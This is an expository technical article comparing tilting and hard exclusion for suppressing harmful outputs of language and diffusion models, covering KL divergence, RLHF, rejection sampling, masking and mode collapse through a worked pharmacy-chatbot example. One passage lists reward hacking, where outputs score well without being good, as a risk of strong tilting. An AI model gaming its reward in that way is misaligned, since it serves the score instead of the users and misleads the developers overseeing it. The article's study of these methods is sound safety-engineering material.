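# Soft tilting versus hard exclusion as ways to remove unwanted model outputs

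## Output distributions and three ways to change them

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other material by drawing at random from a probability distribution learned from examples. Some of its possible outputs are ones developers would rather never appeared, such as insults, instructions for violence and false medical claims. Developers can address these in two broad ways. Tilting lowers the probability of each output according to how bad it is. Hard exclusion gives every output in a chosen set a probability of exactly zero. The choice affects how varied the remaining outputs are, how often a very rare and very harmful one still appears, and what a developer can honestly promise to users.

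### How a language model assigns probabilities

A language model writes one token, a word or a piece of a word, at a time. A typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens. At each step, the network takes in the text so far and computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

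Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole text. If "Your" has probability 0.4 as the first word of a reply, "order" has 0.5 after "Your", and "shipped" has 0.3 after "Your order", then a reply opens with "Your order shipped" with probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06. The full distribution is too large to list. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the number of possible hundred-token texts at roughly 10^470 for a vocabulary of 50,000, although finding the probability of any one of them takes only a hundred softmax calculations. Developers therefore cannot check every output and remove the bad ones, so they need a rule that also works on outputs nobody has seen.

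The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, because *e* raised to any finite power is positive. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the base model, meaning the model before any intervention, gives some probability to every possible text, including the worst ones. The base model therefore has full support, where the support of a distribution is the set of outputs with probability above zero. We write a(y) for the base model's probability of an output y.

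Small probabilities also add up over a long text. Aboulalaâ considers a model whose implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3 percent at each step. Over 500 tokens, the chance of avoiding all of them is about one in four million. Chatbot developers usually trim this tail before each draw, for instance by keeping only the most probable tokens that together make up 95 percent and setting the rest to zero. This removes improbable tokens whether or not they are harmful, so a dangerous continuation remains if it is likely.

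### One bot, three operations

An online pharmacy's customer-service bot, for example, has to deal with orders and refunds without giving dangerous medical advice. In *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT health advice that almost killed a pastor*, Bonk (2026) reported a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT gave "extremely dangerous medical recommendations" about a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung.

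A customer writes that she forgot yesterday's pill. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the base model has only four possible replies: "Ask your pharmacist" (60 percent), "Take a look at the leaflet" (25 percent), "Probably fine either way" (10 percent) and "Take two pills today" (5 percent). With some medicines, such as blood thinners, taking a double dose can cause serious bleeding.

The developer can reweight the replies by a score. The score can be an energy, where high means bad, or a reward, which is an energy with its sign reversed. The term "energy" comes from physics, where low-energy states are the likely ones. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) uses it to describe systems from classifiers to robot planning, with costs and constraints adding energy and rewards subtracting it. Tilting multiplies a(y) by exp(−λ × energy), where λ is the tilt strength,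 and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose λ is 1 and the vague reply has an energy of 0.69, the dangerous reply 3.91, and the other two zero. Tilting then halves the vague reply's weight and divides the dangerous reply's by fifty. The weights become 0.60, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.001. Dividing them by their total, 0.901, reduces dangerous advice from one reply in 20 to one in 901.

The developer could instead have software check each finished reply before the customer sees it. If the reply is "Take two pills today", the software discards it and draws another. Statisticians call this rejection sampling, and the share of replies that pass, here 95 percent, is the acceptance rate.

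The developer can instead forbid the token "two" after "Take" while the bot is writing, which is called constrained decoding, or masking. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes setting a forbidden token's logit to minus infinity. The softmax then gives that token a probability of exactly zero. Two of the four replies begin with "Take", and their combined probability is 30 percent. With "two" forbidden, only "a" can follow "Take", so the leaflet reply's probability becomes the full 30 percent.

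| Reply | Base model | Reweight by score | Discard and redraw | Forbid "two" after "Take" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask your pharmacist | 60% | 66.6% | 63.2% | 60% |
| Take a look at the leaflet | 25% | 27.7% | 26.3% | 30% |
| Probably fine either way | 10% | 5.5% | 10.5% | 10% |
| Take two pills today | 5% | 0.11% | 0 | 0 |

The methods in the two right-hand columns both exclude the dangerous reply completely, but they give the harmless replies different probabilities. Redrawing leaves the pharmacist reply 2.4 times as likely as the leaflet reply, as in the base model. Masking lowers the ratio to 2, because the bot still opens with "Take" as often as before but has fewer ways to continue.

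### What the developer wants, and how to draw it

That disagreement comes from treating two separate questions as one. The first is which distribution over outputs the developer wants, which is the target. The second is how closely the sampler, the procedure that produces outputs, follows that target.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that developers adapting language models to human preferences should separate the choice of a target distribution from the method of generating text from it. (RL is reinforcement learning, a way of training by reward.) The paper's example is a dialogue system that must never curse. The target distribution gives probability zero to every text containing a curse and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. This fully defines the target but doesn't specify how to generate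 text from it. Such a target is called the filtered distribution, which is the base model's distribution conditioned on the output being allowed.

In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) try several ways to reach the filtered distribution in an even smaller case, a model that must never produce the token "bad". A developer could sample many texts, delete those containing "bad" and train the model further on the rest. The trained model would use the word less often, but its softmax would still give the token a nonzero probability. Masking the token at every step reduces that probability to zero but, as with the pharmacy bot, distorts the remaining distribution. Sampling from the base model until a text without "bad" appears gives exactly the filtered distribution, but it discards a very large number of drafts when few texts pass.

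Whether a method is soft or hard depends on its target, and a method that discards outputs can have either kind. Dai and Du give a rejection rule for drawing from a tilted distribution, which accepts each finished output with a probability that falls as its energy rises. At the pharmacy, the checker would pass every pharmacist and leaflet reply, half of the vague replies and one in fifty of the dangerous ones, chosen at random. The distribution of passed replies would match the "Reweight by score" column exactly. Training, redrawing and masking are samplers, and developers can aim most samplers at either kind of target, with varying accuracy.

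Korbak and colleagues point out that separating the target from the sampler also distinguishes two kinds of failure. If the pharmacy bot tells someone to double a dose, the energy for that reply may have been too low, which would make the target wrong, or the energy may have been right and the sampler strayed from the target. More computation or longer training can fix a poor sampler but not a wrong energy, which a more accurate sampler would follow more closely.

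The same two questions apply to image generators. Most are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. They also define a distribution over all their possible outputs.

### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

To judge how closely a sampler follows its target, or how far a target lies from the base model, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q it is

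KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

with the sum running over all outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it depends on their order. Where one of the two is a target and the other a model in training, the usual names are forward KL for KL(target‖model) and reverse KL for KL(model‖target). *FlowCPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, locates the difference in the weights: forward KL weights each error by the target's probabilities, reverse KL by the model's own.

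Sort the pharmacy's replies into safe and dangerous. The base model gives 95 percent and 5 percent. Take a target of 99.9 percent and 0.1 percent:

- forward KL = 0.999 × log(0.999/0.95) + 0.001 × log(0.001/0.05) ≈ 0.046 nats
- reverse KL = 0.95 × log(0.95/0.999) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.001) ≈ 0.148 nats

If the target changes to full exclusion, with 100 percent on the safe reply and 0 on the dangerous one, forward KL barely changes. It is log(1/0.95), or about 0.051 nats. Reverse KL becomes infinite because it contains the term 0.05 × log(0.05/0), and it stays infinite as long as the model gives the dangerous reply any probability above zero, even one in a billion. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) concludes that standard language models are all infinitely far from the filtered distribution in reverse KL, because they have full support. Reverse KL therefore cannot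 rank a nearly perfect model above a terrible one, although forward KL still can.

The two directions also penalize abandoned outputs differently. Suppose the target splits evenly between two good replies and the model only ever gives one of them. Under reverse KL, the missing reply contributes nothing to the sum, but the other contributes a finite penalty of log 2, or 0.69 nats. Forward KL is infinite. *TMPO* (2026), another paper on image generators, therefore slightly overstates the case when it says that reverse KL lets a model collapse onto a single kind of output "without penalty". Aboulalaâ notes that ordinary language-model training minimizes forward KL from the training text. This pushes the model to cover everything in that text without directly penalizing it for covering much more, which helps explain why base models have such a broad range of outputs.

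### Two meanings of "fidelity"

Papers on this subject often report "fidelity", which has two meanings. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean that samples follow the language model's exact distribution given the constraint. Redrawing has perfect fidelity in this sense, but masking does not. In image research, the word usually describes single outputs. *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) uses it for how realistic samples are, and "diversity" for how much of the variety in real data they cover.

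A method can stay close to the base model and still produce poor samples, or the reverse. A pharmacy bot that answers every question with "Ask your pharmacist" writes a flawless sentence each time but loses most of the base model's distribution. A clumsy model behind a perfect redraw filter keeps its distribution intact but still writes clumsy sentences. The survey *Privacy-Preserving Generative Models* (2025) uses "fidelity" for both properties, at the level of populations and individual samples respectively, so the word alone doesn't show which one a paper measured. "Closeness to the base model" and "sample quality" are clearer names. Measurements of sample quality and diversity also need some caution, because Räisä and colleagues tested the common metrics on simple artificial cases with known answers, and every metric failed many of them.

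### What a method has to get right

Rare but severe outputs are the first thing to check. At a rate of one dangerous reply in 901, a bot that had this conversation a million times would give about 1,100 dangerous replies. If a single bad reply can kill someone, a better average score does little to show that the bot is safe.

A method can also distort the rest of the distribution too much, either by losing diversity or by drifting away from the base model. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them valid, where the filtered distribution gives the valid ones 20, 44 and 36 percent. One candidate model produces valid outputs 98 percent of the time but puts 88 percent of its probability on one of them, leaving 10 percent for the other two. Another is valid only 93 percent of the time but keeps the three in the right proportions. Total variation distance is the largest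 difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of outputs. By this measure, the first model is 0.54 away from the filtered distribution and the second only 0.07. Someone comparing the models on validity alone would still choose the first.

A guarantee is a statement a developer can make about every output, not just about outputs on average, and it matters exactly which outputs it covers. The zeros in the pharmacy table hold for one known sentence that the checker always catches. Suppose the 5 percent were instead made up of many dangerous replies in different wordings, and the checker missed 2 percent of them. The redrawing bot would then give dangerous advice about once in 951 replies, only slightly better than the reweighted bot's once in 901. Its guarantee would still be true, but only for the replies that the checker recognizes.

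## How tilting and exclusion are related mathematically

Tilting and exclusion both find the distribution that meets the developer's requirement while staying as close as possible to the base model. "Close" here means a small KL(q‖a), where q is the candidate distribution and a is the base model. KL(q‖a) stays finite when q excludes an output that a can produce, whereas KL(a‖q) would be infinite, so using KL(q‖a) lets us compare the two methods.

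### Tilting as a trade between score and closeness

Suppose the developer wants a high average reward but doesn't want to stray far from the base model. With r(y) for the reward of output y, the quantity to maximize is

J(q) = (average of r(y) under q) − (1/λ) × KL(q‖a).

The second term is the KL penalty, and a larger λ reduces the penalty for moving away from the base model. Developers maximize this objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots on people's judgments of their replies. Some papers write β for the penalty weight, so that β = 1/λ, while others use β for λ itself.

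The best possible q is the tilted distribution, and Dymetman proves it in a few lines. Let p_λ(y) = a(y) × exp(λ × r(y)) / Z, where Z is the total of all the weights. Then log p_λ(y) = log a(y) + λ × r(y) − log Z. Putting this into the definition of KL(q‖p_λ) gives

KL(q‖p_λ) = KL(q‖a) − λ × (average of r under q) + log Z.

The first two terms on the right equal −λ × J(q), so

J(q) = (1/λ) × ( log Z − KL(q‖p_λ) ).

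Z does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. J is therefore largest only at q = p_λ. By the same equation, any other q falls short of that maximum by KL(q‖p_λ) divided by λ, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) explains. Since reward is energy with its sign reversed, exp(λ × r) equals exp(−λ × energy), the factor that the pharmacy's developer used.

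This holds for the pharmacy bot. At λ = 1, maximizing J means minimizing the sum of the average energy and the KL divergence from the base model, in nats. The sum is 0.265 + 0 = 0.265 for the base model, 0.073 + 0.051 = 0.124 for the filtered distribution, and 0.043 + 0.061 = 0.104 for the tilted distribution. The tilted distribution's sum equals −log 0.901, where 0.901 is the total of the weights, and no distribution over the four replies has a lower one. The filtered distribution's sum is higher because filtering doesn't lower the probability of the vague reply, which also has some energy.

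Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, exp(λ × r) is the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. A filter follows the same rule, but its evidence is either one or zero.

The tilt also solves a problem with no trade-off in it. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, fixes the average reward and asks which distribution with that average is closest to the base model. If q has the same average reward as p_λ, then

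KL(q‖a) = KL(q‖p_λ) + KL(p_λ‖a),

so every q other than the tilt costs more. Among all the ways to bring the pharmacy bot's average energy down to 0.043, the tilt changes the bot least.

### Exclusion as the closest allowed distribution

Now suppose the developer requires that the bot never produce an unwanted output at all. Many distributions meet this requirement, including that of a bot that only ever writes "Ask your pharmacist". Let A₁ be the base model's probability of producing an allowed output, and A₀ = 1 − A₁ its probability of producing an unwanted one. The filtered distribution p* gives each allowed output the probability a(y)/A₁ and every other output zero. For any q that produces only allowed outputs, replacing a(y) with A₁ × p*(y) in the definition of KL(q‖a) gives

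KL(q‖a) = KL(q‖p*) − log A₁.

The last term is the same for every such q, so p* is the closest, with a divergence of −log A₁. For the pharmacy, this is −log 0.95, or 0.051 nats. For the bot with a single reply, it is −log 0.60, or 0.51 nats, about ten times as much.

Kim and colleagues point out that p* does not distort the model's knowledge, because it keeps the relative probabilities of allowed outputs. If the base model assigns "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" 100 times the probability of the same sentence with "Africa" instead, so does the filtered model.

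In information theory, the I-projection of a distribution onto a set of distributions is the member of that set closest to it. Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, studied sets defined by fixed averages, such as all distributions with an average energy of 0.043. The I-projection onto such a set is always the starting distribution multiplied by a constant and an exponential, except that it may be zero on some outputs. Both methods fit this form, since the tilt has the exponential and no zeros, while the filter has zeros on the unwanted outputs and a constant factor everywhere else. "Never produce an unwanted output" is also a requirement about an average: if allowed outputs score one and unwanted outputs score zero, the average score must be exactly one.

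### When the score is yes or no

The two methods are most alike when the score only separates allowed outputs from unwanted ones. Give allowed outputs a reward of one and unwanted outputs a reward of zero. The tilt then multiplies every allowed output by the same factor, e^λ, and leaves the unwanted ones alone before rescaling. The odds of an unwanted output, meaning its probability divided by that of an allowed one, become

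(A₀/A₁) × exp(−λ).

Each unit of λ therefore divides the odds by about 2.7. Dymetman calls the probability of an allowed output the validity, μ, and gives exact formulas linking it to the tilt strength and to the KL cost:

- μ(λ) = A₁e^λ / (A₀ + A₁e^λ)
- λ(μ) = log( μ/(1 − μ) ) + log( A₀/A₁ )
- KL cost = μ × log( μ/A₁ ) + (1 − μ) × log( (1 − μ)/A₀ )

With a yes/no score, the tilted model diverges further from the base model as the tilt raises validity above the base model's level. This divergence never exceeds −log A₁, which is the divergence full exclusion produces.

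The formula for λ(μ) also shows that the effect of a given λ depends on how often the base model is valid. Reaching 90 percent validity takes a λ of about 4.4 if the base model is valid 10 percent of the time, 2.2 if it is valid half the time, and zero if it is valid 90 percent of the time. Dymetman recommends choosing μ and calculating λ from it, which requires an estimate of A₁, for instance from running the checker on a batch of base-model outputs. Lakshminarayanan, Phadake and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Constraint-Aware Diffusion Predictive Control*, instead adjust the tilt strength using feedback. Their controller plans movements with a diffusion model, under safety rules that may be newer than the model, such as avoiding an obstacle that has just appeared. At each step, it raises the tilt strength if the share of proposed plans that break a rule is above a chosen limit, and lowers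 it if the share is below.

Suppose the base model produces an unwanted output once in 1,000 replies, and the developer wants to reduce that to one in a million. The formula gives λ = log 999,999 + log(0.001/0.999), or about 6.91. A service that answers a billion queries would still produce about 1,000 of these outputs. The KL divergence from the base model is already 99 percent of its value under full exclusion, which is only 0.001 nats. Another thousandfold reduction takes another 6.91 units of λ and adds almost no KL divergence. At λ = 13.8, the developer should expect about one case in a billion queries, and no finite λ brings the probability to zero.

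### The limit of a very strong tilt

Dymetman's Theorem 3.1 shows that, as λ grows without bound, the probability of each output under the yes/no tilt approaches its probability under the filtered distribution. The total variation distance between the two distributions and the forward KL divergence, KL(p*‖p_λ), both shrink to zero. The reverse KL divergence, KL(p_λ‖p*), is infinite at every finite λ, because the tilt keeps the base model's full support. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) had already established the convergence of the individual probabilities and of the total variation distance, and Dymetman added the result for forward KL.

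The total variation distance is the unwanted probability that remains after tilting, A₀/(A₀ + A₁e^λ), and the forward KL divergence is log(1 + (A₀/A₁)e^(−λ)). In the example with λ = 6.91, both are about one in a million.

The same asymmetry between forward and reverse KL affects an auditor trying to tell from outputs whether they came from the filter or the tilt. Forward KL is the average evidence per output when the filter is the source. Each clean output then provides only about a millionth of a nat of evidence for the filter, so the auditor would need about three million of them before the odds in the filter's favor reached 20 to 1. Reverse KL is the average evidence per output when the tilt is the source. It is infinite because the tilt occasionally produces an unwanted output, and a single one proves that the filter was not the source.

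The limit also depends on keeping the KL penalty. Without it, every distribution that produces only allowed outputs gets the full reward of one, so a bot that always gives the same allowed reply scores as well as the filtered distribution. With even a tiny penalty, the filtered distribution scores highest among these because it is closest to the base model. This assumes the optimizer can reach any distribution. A real network trained with a very large λ often concentrates on a few acceptable outputs instead (mode collapse).

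### Graded scores

This relationship also holds for graded scores. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues penalize plans by how badly they break the rules, so hitting an obstacle head-on receives a larger penalty than clipping it, but every plan that obeys the rules has a penalty of exactly zero. They prove that tilting by such a penalty keeps the relative probabilities of the safe plans unchanged at every strength, while the probability of breaking a rule falls toward zero as the strength increases. Unwanted outputs can therefore have any positive energies, as long as the acceptable ones all have the same energy.

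The methods differ in kind when the energy varies among outputs the developer would accept. Suppose the pharmacy bot can give a clear reply with energy 0, a wordy one with energy 1, a vague one with energy 2 or a dangerous one with energy 8. The developer can tilt by these energies or exclude only the dangerous reply.

| Reply | Energy | Base model | Tilt, λ = 0.1 | Tilt, λ = 1 | Tilt, λ = 3 | Exclude the dangerous reply |
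|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | 0.600 | 0.630 | 0.829 | 0.975 | 0.601 |
| Wordy | 1 | 0.299 | 0.284 | 0.152 | 0.024 | 0.299 |
| Vague | 2 | 0.100 | 0.086 | 0.019 | 0.0004 | 0.100 |
| Dangerous | 8 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 5 in 10 million | 6 in 100 trillion | 0 |
| KL cost (nats) | | 0 | 0.002 | 0.134 | 0.411 | 0.001 |

At λ = 1, the tilt makes the dangerous reply about 2,000 times rarer. It also halves the probability of the wordy reply and cuts that of the vague one by four fifths. Tilting moves the distribution 0.134 nats from the original, more than 130 times as far as exclusion does. Exclusion leaves the probabilities of the three harmless replies almost unchanged.

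The KL divergence has two parts, one from moving probability from the dangerous reply to the three harmless ones and one from rearranging probability among those three. The first part, which makes the bot safer, is about 0.001 nats, and the second accounts for more than 99 percent of the total. A tilt with a yes/no score, which gives the three harmless replies the same energy, could make the dangerous reply just as rare at λ = 7.7 with a divergence of about 0.001 nats. Nearly all of the divergence therefore comes from the graded energies, not from the tilt leaving the dangerous reply some probability.

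Lowering λ to 0.1 keeps the harmless replies fairly close to their original probabilities, but the dangerous reply is still about half as common as before. Even this weak tilt moves the distribution twice as far from the original as removing the dangerous reply completely would. A single λ controls how strongly the tilt acts on both the dangerous and the harmless replies, so the developer cannot set the two strengths separately without changing the energies.

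Increasing the tilt strength moves the model away from the filter the developer intended. Dymetman shows that when some outputs reach the highest value of a graded reward, the tilted model converges to the base model conditioned on those outputs. Here, the bot would always give the clear reply, and its KL divergence from the base model would be −log 0.60, or 0.51 nats. The wordy and vague replies would disappear along with the dangerous one, although the developer never meant to forbid them. The same formula applies to image generators, with the reward measured on the finished image. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) lists mode collapse and reward hacking, in which outputs score well without being good, as risks of a large tilt strength in those models.

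### When the extra reweighting is useful

A developer may well want fewer vague replies. If the energy measures something that should become rarer across its whole range, such as rudeness or unhelpfulness, then this reweighting is the purpose of the tilt. No other method reaches the same average energy with a smaller KL divergence from the original model. In the example, tilting at λ = 1 lowers the average energy from 0.507 to 0.189. Excluding the dangerous reply lowers it only to 0.500, because a reply that appears once in 1,000 times contributes little to the average, even if its energy is high.

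Exclusion could lower the average further by forbidding more outputs. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) compare the two approaches in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. To study what individual features inside an image-recognition model respond to, they look for realistic images that activate a chosen feature strongly. Exclusion keeps only images whose activation is above a cut-off, while tilting makes images with higher activation more likely. They prove that if both methods reach the same average activation, the tilt is at least as close to the original distribution of images. In a simple two-dimensional test with the average score set to 5, 6 and 7, the tilt's total variation distance from the starting distribution was 0.15, 0.31 and 0.51, while the cut-off's was 0.20, 0.42 and 0.62.

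In the pharmacy example, excluding both the vague and the dangerous reply lowers the average energy to 0.333, with a KL divergence of 0.106 nats from the original distribution. A tilt with λ of about 0.43 reaches the same average with a third of the divergence, 0.035 nats, but it still gives the vague reply 5 percent of the time and the dangerous reply about 4 times in 100,000. Because the theorem compares averages, it isn't a reason to prefer the tilt for a developer whose concern is the dangerous reply. *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint* (2026) similarly notes that guiding diffusion models with a reward generally doesn't ensure that every sample obeys a constraint, which matters when a violation would break a physical law or an operating rule.

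### Choosing a cut-off

To exclude outputs on a graded scale, the developer must first decide where acceptable outputs end. This is easy in the example, because any limit between 2 and 8 removes only the dangerous reply. A limit just below 2 also removes the vague reply, which makes up a tenth of the bot's output, and the filtered distribution's KL divergence from the original rises from 0.001 to 0.106 nats. Zhou and colleagues show that an arbitrarily small shift in a cut-off can make the KL divergence between the old and new filtered distributions infinite, because one still contains outputs that the other has lost. A small change in λ changes a tilted distribution only slightly. In their test at an average score of 7, raising the target average by 0.08 moved the cut-off's distribution by 0.035 in total variation and the tilted one by 0.019.

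A cut-off also ignores differences in score between outputs on the same side of it. It leaves the relative probability of an output just inside the limit unchanged, and removes one just outside as completely as the worst. This can be an advantage when the scores are noisy. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) grades replies as Safe, Low, Medium or High in harm, and counts a reply as harmful if its grade is Medium or above or can't be read. When people checked 117 rewritten replies, they judged all of them Safe, while the automatic grader rated 114 as Safe and three as Low. Those three disagreements did not affect the yes/no decision, but a tilt based on the grades would have made the three replies slightly rarer needlessly. None of the 117 replies was harmful, so the check could not measure how often the grader misses harmful replies.

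Tilting needs no cut-off, but its effect depends on the exact energies the grader assigns. If the grader had given the dangerous reply an energy of 5 instead of 8, the tilt at λ = 1 would have left it 20 times as common. Exclusion with a limit of 4 would have given the same result as before. A developer therefore has a good reason to use exclusion if they trust the grader to separate acceptable replies from unacceptable ones, but not to measure how much worse one reply is than another.

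A developer can also use both methods at once, because exclusion is equivalent to giving the forbidden outputs infinite energy. In the example, combining the weak tilt at λ = 0.1 with full exclusion of the dangerous reply makes the bot slightly clearer on average and changes its output distribution by about 0.003 nats. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' controller also combines the methods. It tilts the model toward safe plans, then chooses only among plans that pass a check. If no plan passes, even after extra sampling, it continues with its previous plan.

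## Training a model toward a tilted or filtered distribution

The formulas so far identify the best distribution, but they don't produce a model that follows it. Most developers try to produce one by training, which adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its logits, until its output distribution resembles the target. The trained model then generates text at its normal speed without a checker. However, training never excludes an output completely, and it can make the model's outputs much less varied.

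### From a sample to a gradient

Korbak and colleagues start with reinforcement learning that has no KL penalty. In this setting, the model that maximizes average reward writes only the highest-scoring text, or only the few texts that tie for the highest score. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because the objective does not reward variety. Researchers had already seen models collapse in this way in translation, summarization and code generation.

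With the penalty added, training fits the network's distribution to the tilted distribution. The gap between the highest possible J and the J of any distribution, including that of a half-trained network, equals that distribution's reverse KL divergence from the tilted distribution, divided by λ. Any change to the network that raises J therefore lowers this divergence by λ times the increase in J. Statisticians call this variational inference, which means approximating a posterior with the closest member of a family of simpler distributions.

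Write π(y) for the current model's probability of output y. One training step then works as follows:

1. The model writes several replies to a prompt.
2. A scorer gives each reply a reward r(y).
3. The training software subtracts (1/λ) × log(π(y)/a(y)) from each reward. This lowers the score of replies that have become more likely than in the base model and raises the score of those that have become less likely.
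4. The software subtracts the average score, which leaves each reply's advantage over a typical one.
5. The software changes the parameters to make replies with positive advantages more likely and replies with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

Step 5 changes the parameters in the direction of the average of advantage × ∇log π(y), where the gradient ∇log π(y) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log probability of y fastest. Kruszewski and colleagues reproduce the proof that this average equals −1/λ times the gradient of KL(π‖p_λ).

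In the pharmacy bot example with four replies and λ = 1, the model starts out equal to the base model, so the penalty is zero. The average reward is −0.26, so the advantages are +0.26 for the pharmacist and leaflet replies, −0.43 for the vague reply and −3.65 for the dangerous one. Training lowers the dangerous reply's probability to about 1/45 of its original value. Its reward is still −3.91, but the penalty term now adds 3.81, for a score of −0.10. All four replies now have the same score, so every advantage is zero and training stops at the tilted distribution.

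Much of the evidence on lost variety comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and gives it a reward of one or zero. The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average reward for a group of answers to the same question. Some developers drop the KL penalty because they consider it too restrictive for long chains of reasoning.

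### Why training cannot exclude an output

Because the softmax never reaches zero, Kim and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning alone cannot eliminate a text that the base model can produce. This applies to training on cleaned examples and to proximal policy optimization and direct preference optimization, two widely used ways of training chatbots on human preferences.

Cleaned examples are also an inefficient way to teach avoidance. A data set without the word "bad" contains no example of what to avoid, so the model learns only from seeing other words where "bad" might have appeared. Kim and colleagues expect that greatly reducing a word's use this way would take a huge data set. Teaching a model to include a word is easier because every example shows the word in use.

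Setting the probabilities of forbidden tokens to zero by hand would not be enough to reach the filtered distribution, because the model must also adjust the probabilities of earlier tokens to the chance that a forbidden one will follow. If the word "malaria" is forbidden, for example, the model must become less likely to write "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of". The chance that a forbidden token will follow can be very hard to calculate.

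Kim and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that, if P ≠ NP, there is a fast token-by-token base model and a fast yes/no filter whose filtered distribution no fast token-by-token model can match. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. P ≠ NP is widely believed but unproved. It means, roughly, that some problems cannot be solved fast even though a computer can check a proposed solution fast.

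The proof uses logic puzzles, a small example of which is to find true or false values of x1, x2 and x3 that satisfy both "x1 or not x2 or x3" and "not x1 or not x3". True, true, false is a solution, while false, true, false breaks the first condition. Checking an answer is easy, but nobody knows a fast general way to tell whether a long puzzle of this type has a solution.

Suppose the base model writes a puzzle and then a guess at its solution, and the filter allows only texts in which the guess is right. Only solvable puzzles remain, so a token-by-token model with this distribution would have to give every solvable puzzle a positive probability and every unsolvable one a probability of zero, before writing any part of the guess. Multiplying the model's token probabilities for a puzzle would then be a fast test of whether it has a solution, and no such test exists if P ≠ NP.

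This argument also rules out models that can give tokens a probability of exactly zero, so it doesn't depend on the softmax's inability to do so. It doesn't show that any particular safety filter is impossible to match, and some are easy to match. If a text must open with a certain phrase, a developer can start the model after that phrase. Word bans also have exact solutions for n-gram models, which look only at the last few words. Kim and colleagues know of no exact way to build a word ban into a neural language model that generates token by token, and they doubt that one exists, but they haven't proved it.

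### How a strong tilt causes collapse

If the network cannot represent the target, training can at best find the closest model that the network can represent. With a strong tilt, the closest model in reverse KL can be a very narrow one. For two candidate models π and π′ with validities μ and μ′, Dymetman derives

KL(π‖p_λ) − KL(π′‖p_λ) = KL(π‖a) − KL(π′‖a) − λ × (μ − μ′).

The candidates' distances from the base model don't depend on λ, but λ multiplies the difference in validity. Even a tiny advantage in validity therefore outweighs the difference in distance once λ is large enough. In Dymetman's example with five outputs, the well-proportioned candidate lies 0.44 nats from the base model, and the narrow but more often valid one lies 1.22 nats away. Under reverse KL, the narrow candidate is the better fit once λ exceeds about 16.

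The easiest way for a network to reach high validity is to concentrate on a few outputs. It needs to learn only one likely token at each position to repeat a single acceptable text, but matching the filtered distribution requires learning the right probability for each continuation wherever acceptable texts diverge. Training therefore tends toward mode collapse as λ grows.

Dymetman tests this on a model small enough to calculate exactly. Its vocabulary is 0, 1 and 2, and every output has three tokens, so there are 27 possible outputs. The nine whose first and last tokens match are valid. The base model conditions each token on all the earlier ones and produces a valid output about 35 percent of the time. The trained model is a bigram model, which conditions each token only on the previous one, so it has no direct information about the first token when it generates the last.

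Dymetman trained this model with the KL-penalized objective at different tilt strengths. Entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads, starts at about 3.1 nats, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered distribution.

| λ | Entropy (nats) | Most probable outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread widely |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
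| 20 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

Validity rises to almost 1, but the total variation distance from the filtered distribution ends at about 0.67. The best bigram model that Dymetman found was 0.37 away. Eight randomly generated base models gave similar results. At λ = 50, their validity averaged 99.6 percent and their distance averaged 0.70, compared with an average distance of 0.36 for the best bigram models found.

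The limits of the bigram model explain only part of this collapse. A fully valid bigram model can produce at most three of the nine valid outputs, because each middle token must determine the first. The outputs 000, 111 and 222 make up about 51 percent of the filtered distribution, so a model that produced only these, in the right proportions, would be 0.49 away from it. Training failed to find this model, even though it would score higher on the KL-penalized objective than one that produces only 000. Both are fully valid, but its KL divergence from the base model is about 1.7 nats instead of 2.2.

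Dymetman reports a similar failure in a model that could see all the earlier tokens and could therefore represent the filtered distribution exactly. Training at large λ still collapsed because the strong pressure toward validity early in training drew the model to a single output before it could get near the target. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate λ greatly reduced the problem, so raising the tilt strength in stages may help when a developer needs a strong tilt.

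### Training for coverage

To keep a model from abandoning valid outputs, developers can instead minimize the forward KL from the filtered distribution p* to the model, KL(p*‖π). One method is to sample from the base model, keep the outputs that pass the checker and train on those. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that this wastes the rejected samples and can make the model overfit to the limited set that remains.

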